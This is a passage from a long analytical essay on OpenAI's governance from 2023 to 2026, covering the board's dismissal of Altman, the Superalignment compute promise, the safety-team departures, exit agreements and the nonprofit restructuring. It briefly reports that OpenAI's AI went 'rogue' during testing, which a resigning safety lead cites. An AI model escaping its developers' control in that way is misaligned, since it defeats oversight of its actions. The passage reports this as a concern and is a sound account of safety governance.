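The independent directors did not have similar support inside the company. Sutskever believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time. He saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met, and said neither had much contact with him in 2023. The directors knew about Murati's complaints but not whether several hundred engineers would follow her if she stayed, and she did not support them for long.

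Toner was bitter about this, and testified that Murati had been "remarkably passive" and uninterested in telling her team how much her own conversations with the board had contributed to the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati answered that the board had not followed a trustworthy or transparent process. Khaleej Times reports that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She would not defend the decision until they gave one. But much of their justification was evidence she had supplied herself, so they could not explain the decision properly without exposing her and Sutskever.

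This is the most likely reason for their silence, although fear of a lawsuit may also have contributed. In *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, Robison (2023) reports that Toner later said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with what she called an intimidation tactic. The directors' Sunday statement repeated that Altman's lack of transparency had stopped them from supervising the company. It contained no dates, documents or examples, so an employee could not weigh it against several years of working with Altman.

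Sutskever testified that the process was rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters". He is partly right, but he had insisted on secrecy himself. If the directors had interviewed ten executives or warned Microsoft, Altman would probably have heard about it and had time to organise his supporters or win back Sutskever. The secrecy made it possible to dismiss Altman, but it also meant that hardly anyone was ready to defend the decision.

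### Anthropic and the directors' outside ties

On the weekend after the dismissal, the directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies, possibly with Dario Amodei in charge. Sutskever recalled that Dario and Daniela Amodei were both on the call. He said Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. He had been "very unhappy" about the idea.

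Sutskever and Toner disagree about how the talks began. He testified that Toner had told the board about the proposal, and that he did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first contact. He thought the other directors supported it much more than he did, Toner most of all. After the deposition became public, Toner replied in a post that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen" and that he was wrong about the other directors' support (reproduced in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*). In her own testimony, she called a merger "an option worth considering" among difficult ones.

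Palazzolo reported during the crisis, in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei. This is compatible with Toner's denial if another director contacted him, but harder to reconcile with Anthropic having made the first move. Nobody has publicly identified who initiated the contact.

The idea was defensible. The directors needed someone who could run an AI lab immediately, and Amodei had led OpenAI's research. The charter's promise to help a safer project also supported a merger. But Amodei had reportedly tried to get an earlier board to remove Altman, and now led a direct competitor. An employee who heard of the talks could easily conclude that the directors were giving the company to Altman's enemies.

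OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy pursued this idea when she questioned Sutskever in 2025. She established that Toner was associated with Open Philanthropy, that Holden Karnofsky was too, and that Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. She then asked about Toner's October 2023 paper, and later about whether anyone at Anthropic had contacted the directors in November 2023.

Apart from the slip, the links Eddy listed were real, but they do not show that Toner was acting for Anthropic. Sutskever and D'Angelo cast two of the four votes to fire Altman. Sutskever, who started the discussions about Altman, opposed a merger. Murati, who had also criticized Altman, was the first to sign the letter calling for his return.

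The ties still hurt Toner. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had treated such ties mainly as a source of good information and trust. But when Toner, its former employee, had to discipline a chief executive, the ties gave her opponents a simple story about why she had done it. She could have made that story less plausible by leaving Anthropic out of her paper, or by staying out of any discussion of a merger. Her connections still could not have won over OpenAI's staff, because the people she knew best worked elsewhere.

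### Altman's account and the WilmerHale review

Altman denies being dishonest. When Musk's lawyer asked him at the trial whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered, "I believe so." He acknowledged that he had heard people call him deceptive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In March 2024 he apologised for how he had dealt with a former director, clearly Toner, whose actions he believed were harming OpenAI, and said he should have shown more grace and care. The apology confirms that they were in conflict over her conduct, but he did not admit to lying about it.

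The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings that month. The lawyers concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust between the old board and Altman. They did not attribute it to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and had not expected to destabilise the company, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

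The findings fall short of the vindication Altman's supporters have claimed. A board may dismiss a chief executive because it no longer trusts him, without showing that it had no other choice, and WilmerHale accepted that loss of trust was the reason here. The summary also does not settle whether Altman lied to the directors. In an article for The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley said that he had undermined oversight and fostered a "toxic culture of lying". The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* reports that the new board denied their claims.

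OpenAI never published the full report. Zilis testified that this worried her more than anything else about the aftermath, because the public never learned what had happened. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, though he said he was too far removed to judge the investigation. But Altman was already running the company again, and if Taylor and Summers had concluded that he should be removed, they would probably have faced the same threat from the staff. The summary is decent evidence of the old board's motives but much weaker evidence that Altman was honest.

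### Safety, honesty or poor execution

The testimony gives almost no support to what many people guessed in November 2023, that the directors had seen a dangerous new system and tried to stop it. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. Sutskever's memo was mainly about management. Murati said her issue with Altman was "Sam creating chaos", not safety, in testimony quoted by Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. None of them described a model that Altman wanted to release and the board wanted to stop.

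Safety was still part of the reason for some directors. McCauley worried about weak oversight because "the stakes were going to get a lot higher", and Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was not conducive to creating safe AGI. During the weekend Murati told Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit and simply did not want his "hand on agi". They seem to have objected to Altman making later decisions about dangerous systems, regardless of how risky OpenAI's 2023 models were.

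The honesty explanation fits the evidence best. Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati all testified under oath that Altman was deceptive, although they disagreed about whether he should go. Their accounts are not fully independent, because Sutskever relied heavily on Murati. By the time they testified, all four had lost their positions at OpenAI or left to found competing companies. But Toner and Zilis independently remembered the ChatGPT launch, and the director Altman had quoted to Sutskever denied having said it.

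Sutskever, who worked beside Altman for eight years, no longer seems to expect much from finding a better leader. He testified that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will almost certainly be skilled in the use of power, so the choice will resemble one "between different politicians". He thought it would be very hard for a saint to get the job, though worth trying. This is a pessimistic view of any plan to make AI safer by choosing the right leaders and helping them rise.

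The directors' poor execution explains why Altman returned, not why they dismissed him. They could have published specific examples on the first afternoon, prepared a successor who would stay, and got Murati to agree to explain her part. That might have kept more of the staff on their side, particularly those who had complained about Altman. But Microsoft would still have had its money and computing power, and Nadella could still have made his offer by Monday morning. The directors' best chance was probably to persuade a few dozen senior researchers to stay and to accept a much smaller OpenAI. Toner had told the executives that the mission might allow roughly that outcome.

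## The departures from OpenAI's safety teams, 2024

With Toner and McCauley gone from the board, most of the people at OpenAI who worried about catastrophic risk were employees. A job there gives a safety researcher a salary, shares and access to models that outsiders cannot study. But an ordinary employment contract does not guarantee computing power, freedom to publish or a say in when a model is ready. Researchers depend on their leaders' goodwill for these, so employment is largely another form of relational influence. In July 2023 OpenAI gave one team of safety researchers an unusually specific assurance, but both heads of that team had resigned by the following May.

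### The promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The usual training methods rely on people judging a model's answers, and OpenAI expected this to stop working once models understood the task better than the judges did. The team therefore planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, stress-test it, and then use it to do the rest of the research, which would require huge amounts of computing power.

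In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligent AI. Leike was pleased, and wrote in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

The important words are "to date". They tie the promise to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it bought later. They also leave the yearly amount open. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year, adding up to 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing in 2023 and its total then doubled every year:

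| Year | OpenAI's total | Team's share at 20 units a year | Team's share at 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | about 0.6% |

OpenAI would use 1,500 units over the four years. The team would get about 5% of them at 20 units a year, and a little over 1% at 5 units a year. Faster growth would make both shares smaller.

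One of Kahn's sources thought the wording even allowed OpenAI to give 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth, so nobody could have shown before 2027 that it had broken the promise. The announcement also dedicated the computing to "solving the problem" and said many teams would contribute, so OpenAI could arguably have counted other teams' work. The promise could still have been valuable, since even 5 units might be plenty for a team of about 25 people. But anyone negotiating it as a contract would have asked for an amount, a schedule and someone to check compliance.

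### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the computing power, however that figure was interpreted. It received a much smaller share of the ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reset every quarter. Researchers could also request extra chips between budgets, but the leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals. The sources said Mira Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence for Sutskever's memo, took part in the decisions.

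The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. But the sources' accounts agree with what Leike wrote under his own name, that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute".

The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after the fight over Altman in November 2023, while one said the team had faced it from the beginning. Sutskever never returned to work after that fight, and the sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments about chips. If the five are right, the safety researchers lost their best advocate because of the vote to dismiss Altman. The promise to the team apparently depended on one member's popularity with the chief executive, which it should not have.

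Lawfare, a website on law and national security, concluded that the best explanation for the team's end was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. That conclusion may be too quick, because every team at an AI lab wants more chips than it can have, and a manager who sincerely fears superintelligence can still decide each quarter to give them to the next product. This explanation is kinder to OpenAI's leaders but no more reassuring, because it would apply to almost any leader under commercial pressure.

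### The resignations

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI since 2022, quit in April 2024. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May, and Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then disbanded the Superalignment team and moved its members elsewhere in the company.

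Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) reported that Leike still ended by asking OpenAI's staff to "ship" the cultural change the company needed, telling them "I am counting on you".

Altman and Greg Brockman thanked him and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They said their approach relied more on testing the models OpenAI was building than on theories about future ones. They wrote that they did not yet know when they would reach their safety bar for releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). The emphasis on testing is a reasonable research position, but the remark about timelines was another assurance, vaguer than the promise of July 2023.

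By August, Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term risks of AGI remained. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "sort of individually giving up". He also described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about AGI risk, and said the communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what could be published. OpenAI replied that it was proud of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

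The count is one former employee's estimate and covers only the people who worked on AGI. He admitted he could not speak for everyone's reasons. Goldman (2024) noted in May, in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, that many dozens of employees were still working on AI safety, and some former members of the Superalignment team continued similar projects in other groups. Others took their work to competitors. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led alignment work, went to Anthropic in August.

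Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). Seven years earlier, his career guide had recommended safety and policy jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind. He had since become OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, and his team considered how prepared the company and society were for AGI. His explanation for leaving was much milder than Leike's. He wrote, "I think I can be more effective externally" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*). OpenAI dissolved his AGI Readiness team.

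Rosie Campbell, who worked on that team, resigned soon afterwards. Futurism reported that she told colleagues she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year" and that Brundage's exit had prompted hers. OpenAI closed her team a year after she had supported Altman's return to keep the company together.

Campbell repeated her concerns under oath in May 2026, as a witness for Musk. According to The Mendocino Voice, she testified that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward products, and that the directors who joined after the crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. The company had offered her team other jobs, but she saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, and she thought the mission would be difficult to achieve without that work. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether developing AI required massive computing power. She agreed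 that commercial products required it, but said that much computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

The lawyer's question points to OpenAI's best defence, which is that a safety team needs advanced models to study and somebody has to pay for them. The Superalignment plan called for vast amounts of computing power. But when product revenue funds the computing, the product teams have a claim on the same chips, and in 2024 the safety researchers had no comparable claim.

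### The exit agreements

Former employees had a strong reason to keep quiet about all this. OpenAI asked people who left to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was often worth millions of dollars. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the practice back to at least 2017. In a passage Willison quotes, Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who exposed the terms in May 2024, wrote that the ban lasted "for the rest of their lives" and that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. Kokotajlo had declined to sign, at the risk of losing his shares.

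Altman apologised within days, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that the clause should never have been in any document, and that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* discusses this denial alongside a second Vox story based on company documents. Even if Altman's account is accurate, it is bad news for anyone relying on his assurances, because it would mean that his company threatened departing colleagues for years with the loss of most of their savings without his noticing.

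On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It removed the nondisparagement terms from those papers and released former employees from their promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress. The exception would cover the mutual promise that Roose reports between OpenAI and Anthropic's founders, if it was still in force.

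The terms had therefore lasted for about seven years and ended about a week after a journalist described them. During those years OpenAI had several directors and executives who cared a great deal about safety. It is unclear whether any of them objected to the terms or even knew about them, but the terms ended because of publicity rather than private influence.

Publicity does not always work so well. OpenAI lost almost nothing by dropping the clause, had no respectable argument for keeping it, and wanted to go on hiring. Kahn's story about the computing power that the team was promised but never received appeared in the same week, but keeping that promise would have taken scarce chips away from other projects, and the team stayed disbanded.

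The agreements also make the earlier years harder to judge. Many people left OpenAI before 2024 without public complaint. Some were surely content, but an outsider could not tell them from anyone who kept quiet to protect several million dollars in equity. Even some of Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their equity.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI labs, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo was among them, and six signed anonymously. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they worried about were legal. They asked the labs to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements over risk, set up an anonymous way of reaching directors, regulators and outside experts, support open criticism,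 and promise not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed. The signatories had tried raising concerns inside a company and now wanted firmer protection than a manager's goodwill, but they could still only ask the companies to agree.

### What the safety staff left behind

The researchers who left had done useful work. In December 2023 the Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for human supervisors, who may one day have to oversee systems smarter than they are. One of Kahn's sources said a lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas. According to Goldman, people working on AGI safety invented some of the most effective ways to stop today's chatbots from writing malware or explaining how to make biological weapons. Published methods are probably the most durable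 thing a safety employee can produce, since they remain useful after the team has gone and competitors can use them too.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, also published in December 2023, defined levels of risk for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks, and stated that OpenAI would not release a model that still rated "high" after safeguards. An employee arguing with a product manager could now cite a written rule instead of a general concern. But OpenAI could rewrite the rule and reorganise the people who applied it. In August 2026 it disbanded the Preparedness team. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) classed this as a hazard because it removed dedicated oversight of catastrophic risks.

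The OpenAI official in charge of catastrophic risk also stepped down in 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In February 2026, OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web describes as the successor to Superalignment. The team had lasted 16 months, and OpenAI made its leader "chief futurist".

OpenAI continued safety testing after most of the people discussed here had left. In the autumn of 2026, it shelved the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This is the best recent evidence that internal safety work can stop a release. Some of those who left may deserve part of the credit for making such tests normal, but it is impossible to say how much because every leading lab was developing them at about the same time.

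Kokotajlo had hoped this kind of work would lead to laws. He told Goldman that the plan in 2022 was for the labs to assess the long-term risks and make voluntary commitments about what they would do if a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Legislators would then use those commitments as a template. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put legal limits on developing the most powerful models. Kokotajlo called this "a betrayal of the plan". He and another former colleague, William Saunders, wrote to the bill's sponsor that OpenAI's complaints "do not seem in good faith". The governor vetoed the bill that September.

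The exits themselves achieved less than the letter that brought Altman back. Nearly the whole staff had threatened to leave together in that letter. In 2024, about fourteen people left over several months, each for their own reasons, and no safety team was restored as a result. Numbers and coordination explain part of the difference, and the kind of work these people did explains the rest. A company can't build its next model if the engineers who train it leave, but it can sell a product without the people who study long-term risks. Their departure may even free some chips for other work. Safety researchers therefore have less leverage than other researchers who are equally hard to replace, and their leverage comes mostly from being able to embarrass the company.

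Leike's posts and Kahn's sources gave the public, including anyone considering a similar job, a detailed account of how OpenAI had treated a safety promise. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left the same month, suggested another reason people inside had struggled. She wrote that tech companies can weaken their critics by sowing division among those who raise concerns. Goldman took this to refer to OpenAI's separate teams for ethics, safety and governance.

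### Robinson's resignation and the argument over staying

David Robinson announced his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, after three and a half years at OpenAI. He had led transparency work on the safety team and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thought the problem was OpenAI's culture, not a missing rule, and told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken".

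In his essay, Robinson wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error". He thought this was becoming too dangerous as the models grew more capable, and cited the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him calling his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". He wanted AI labs to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and several layers of backup prevent one person's mistake from becoming a disaster, and wrote that AI companies "don't know how" to do this but other people do.

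An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the company's assurance that it would not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures are sensible but do not address the complaint that staff hurrying from launch to launch have too little time to be careful.

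Robinson's diagnosis is close to the one Leike gave two years earlier. Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants also suggests that good intentions inside the company will not be enough. Nuclear plants are careful partly because a regulator can refuse them a licence or shut them down, and no employee writing a safety report has that power, however much the chief executive respects them.

Five days later Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, published an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work" (Bengio, 2026). He told those who truly prioritise safety that it was time to leave the frontier companies. He argued that safety work there was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. In his view, their chief executives had talked about the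 danger for years without doing enough about it. He rejected two common excuses, that China would otherwise get there first and that each company was the only one that would use the technology morally.

He also said that for years he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, which he now calls motivated reasoning. Kokotajlo had noticed something similar at OpenAI, where majority opinion and incentives shaped which views seemed reasonable. He was not surprised that each company concluded that humanity would benefit if that company won the race. If the two men are right, a person with a large salary and interesting work at a lab is badly placed to judge whether staying does any good.

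Bengio is not a neutral judge either, because he wants to recruit people for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, which is a lot for a nonprofit but far too little to match what researchers would give up by leaving a leading lab.

There is a good case for staying, and Bengio himself grants part of it, that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Some safety research needs the newest models, which outsiders often cannot examine properly. If the most worried researchers all left, the labs would go on building, and their replacements might worry less. Somebody also has to run tests like the ones that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Even Kokotajlo did not regret joining OpenAI. He thought he had learned useful things and "probably made a positive difference", and wished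 only that he had left sooner.

Other jobs can preserve some of this access. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, which independently evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. Benton argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, so working for a better one does not solve the problem. An outside evaluator can publish conclusions that an employer would prefer to keep private. But unless the law requires a company to give access to its systems, the evaluator needs the company's permission to examine them, so it too depends on the company's goodwill.

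Whether a safety researcher should stay or leave probably depends on the job. Someone whose test can delay a launch gives up much more influence by leaving than someone whose research depends on whatever chips are left over each quarter, as the Superalignment team's did. Before accepting a job like that, an applicant would be wise to ask for a written guarantee of the computing budget and the right to publish. If the lab refuses, that is a sign that its spoken assurance is unreliable.

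Employees can also stay and speak publicly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, key staff still at the company openly endorsed his warning. Before May 2024, even people who had already left OpenAI could have lost their shares for speaking out like this.

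## OpenAI's restructuring and the Musk trial, 2024–2026

By late 2024 Altman had won the fight with his board, and many of OpenAI's safety researchers had left. People worried about catastrophic risk still had one protection that did not depend on his goodwill. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors were legally required to pursue its mission of benefiting humanity. OpenAI then proposed to end that control, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California made it partly back down. Elon Musk, who had funded OpenAI based on understandings with his co-founders, sued over the same issue and lost because he had waited too long.

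### The nonprofit's control before 2024

OpenAI began with donations, which OpenAI (2024) puts at $137 million in cash. By 2019, the company estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, so it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could take profits up to a cap, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

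If OpenAI succeeded completely, the caps would give the nonprofit most of the money, and the AGI clause would let it decide not to sell the technology at all. Until then, its directors could run the business for the mission even when this cost investors money. The November 2023 crisis had shown how hard these powers were to use against a popular chief executive, but they were still legally in force.

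On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, so its directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. The corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

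OpenAI said it needed the change to raise money, because investors at this scale wanted conventional shares and a simpler structure. It also objected that the existing arrangement did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, although the arrangement was largely meant to prevent that.

Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI two months earlier, publicly warned of "red flags". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), he worried that a well-funded nonprofit on the side would let the business become a "normal company".

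### The retreat of May 2025

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan leaked. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under state law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charities that hold assets in his state, was also investigating.

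Critics of the plan appealed to both officials. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The same month, former OpenAI employees, scholars and advocates sent both attorneys general an open letter under the name Not For Private Gain. They argued that removing nonprofit control would violate OpenAI's purpose because that control was central to it. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 15 May, accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions".

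By then OpenAI had already conceded the main point, announcing on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control (OpenAI, 2025). Bret Taylor, the board's chair, wrote that the directors made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of both attorneys general. Jennings's office credited "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta.

OpenAI's investors stayed even though the nonprofit kept control. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) reported that SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, had reaffirmed a commitment of up to $30 billion, according to Altman. PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* quotes him as saying the compromise worked well enough for investors that "they're happy to continue to fund us". OpenAI's claim in December that it needed a simpler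 structure was therefore only half right, because investors wanted ordinary shares but could accept a nonprofit that appointed the directors.

### The October 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the shareholdings at closing as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for current and former employees and other investors. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, and the Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

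The group behind the April letter later compared the result with the earlier structure and the abandoned plan. This table condenses part of the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025):

| | Before the change | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of the business | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the directors and must approve safety decisions |
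| Mission and profit | Mission comes first | Directors balance the two | Mission alone counts on safety and security; otherwise directors balance the two |
| AGI | Nonprofit governs it | No special role for the nonprofit | No special role beyond the powers above |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus the warrant |

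The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the most important safety terms, and Delaware imposed nearly the same ones. When directors of the business decide a safety or security question, they may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require extra precautions or stop a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the board of the business but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.

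The other terms concern supervision. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or mission. Senior executives must be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, and the business must report publicly on its mission every year. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. None of OpenAI's earlier safety assurances had an outside enforcer. For example, OpenAI's promise of 20% of computing power to the Superalignment team had no schedule and nobody to check it.

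Still, the Foundation could find these powers hard to use. Apart from Kolter, the same people sat on both boards, so the directors who were supposed to supervise the business were also running it. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The old board did try in November 2023 but failed, and the directors who replaced it had much less reason to try again.

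*OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, in San Jose Inside, quotes other critics who thought the business could make the decisions in practice. The committee's exact powers come partly from a September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published. Its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to give them full-time staff and outside experts.

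Shareholders gained their own power to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any year. This power is hard to use against the Foundation's wishes. If every shareholder voted, a removal the Foundation opposed would need the support of about 90% of the remaining shares, which is impossible without Microsoft's. Removal will become easier if OpenAI issues new shares that dilute the Foundation's stake.

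The charter's promise to help a safer AGI project, which Dario Amodei had feared Microsoft could block, survived in a weaker form. The business adopted the charter as its statement of principles but left the promise out of its certificate of incorporation, so it is hard to enforce.

Both states also gave the Foundation a year to add a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 gave it another such director about a month before the deadline. If the requirement helped create his seat, regulators did more to bring an outside alignment researcher onto OpenAI's board than his long acquaintance with its leaders had.

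### Who changed the terms

The attorneys general had the most influence on OpenAI's change of plans. OpenAI and both states agree that the change followed talks with them, and Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, acknowledged "several changes as a result of those discussions". Jennings hired an investment bank and independent lawyers to examine the deal. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta's office investigated for a year and a half and secured concessions through "extensive negotiations". Both officials had leverage because either could have gone to court and delayed or blocked the transaction while OpenAI was trying to raise tens of billions of dollars.

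The open letters' contribution is harder to judge. Jennings began her review six months before the April letter, so the signatories did not start it. They probably helped with the substance, because Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and the group's lawyers knew the company's old promises and could tell officials which ones the plan would break. Taylor's mention of civic leaders suggests that public pressure also had some effect, though a company giving way to a prosecutor has an obvious reason to credit the public too.

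OpenAI's directors may also have had their own reasons to keep the nonprofit in charge. In early 2025 Musk made an unsolicited offer of $97 billion for control of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from that February that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which would help fend off a hostile takeover. Directors who sit on both boards can use such rights to protect themselves from shareholders. The offer also gave regulators a reason to doubt that roughly $30 billion was a fair price for the nonprofit's interest. Musk's offer may therefore have improved the nonprofit's terms.

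Microsoft's existing contracts with OpenAI gave it bargaining power. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. It gave up being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Microsoft and the other investors also got ordinary shares with uncapped returns, which OpenAI had said investors needed. The regulators had concentrated on safety and control, while the nonprofit gave up its authority over AGI and its claim to all profits above the caps.

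No public evidence shows that anyone's private standing with Altman changed a term of the restructuring. The closest case is a September 2025 conversation between Altman and Bonta about children's safety on ChatGPT. Afterwards, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025), Bonta was "encouraged" by the company's response. The memorandum a month later includes a general commitment to reduce risks to teenagers. But Bonta was supervising OpenAI, so Altman had every reason to satisfy him whether or not they got on, and if anything, the risk was that Altman would win over the regulator.

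Someone may have persuaded Altman privately, since such influence often leaves no record. However, the people he had once listened to did not act as though they could. Brundage, a former senior adviser, criticised the restructuring plan publicly, and Hedley and other former employees wrote to the attorneys general.

### Musk's donations and the quarrel of 2017

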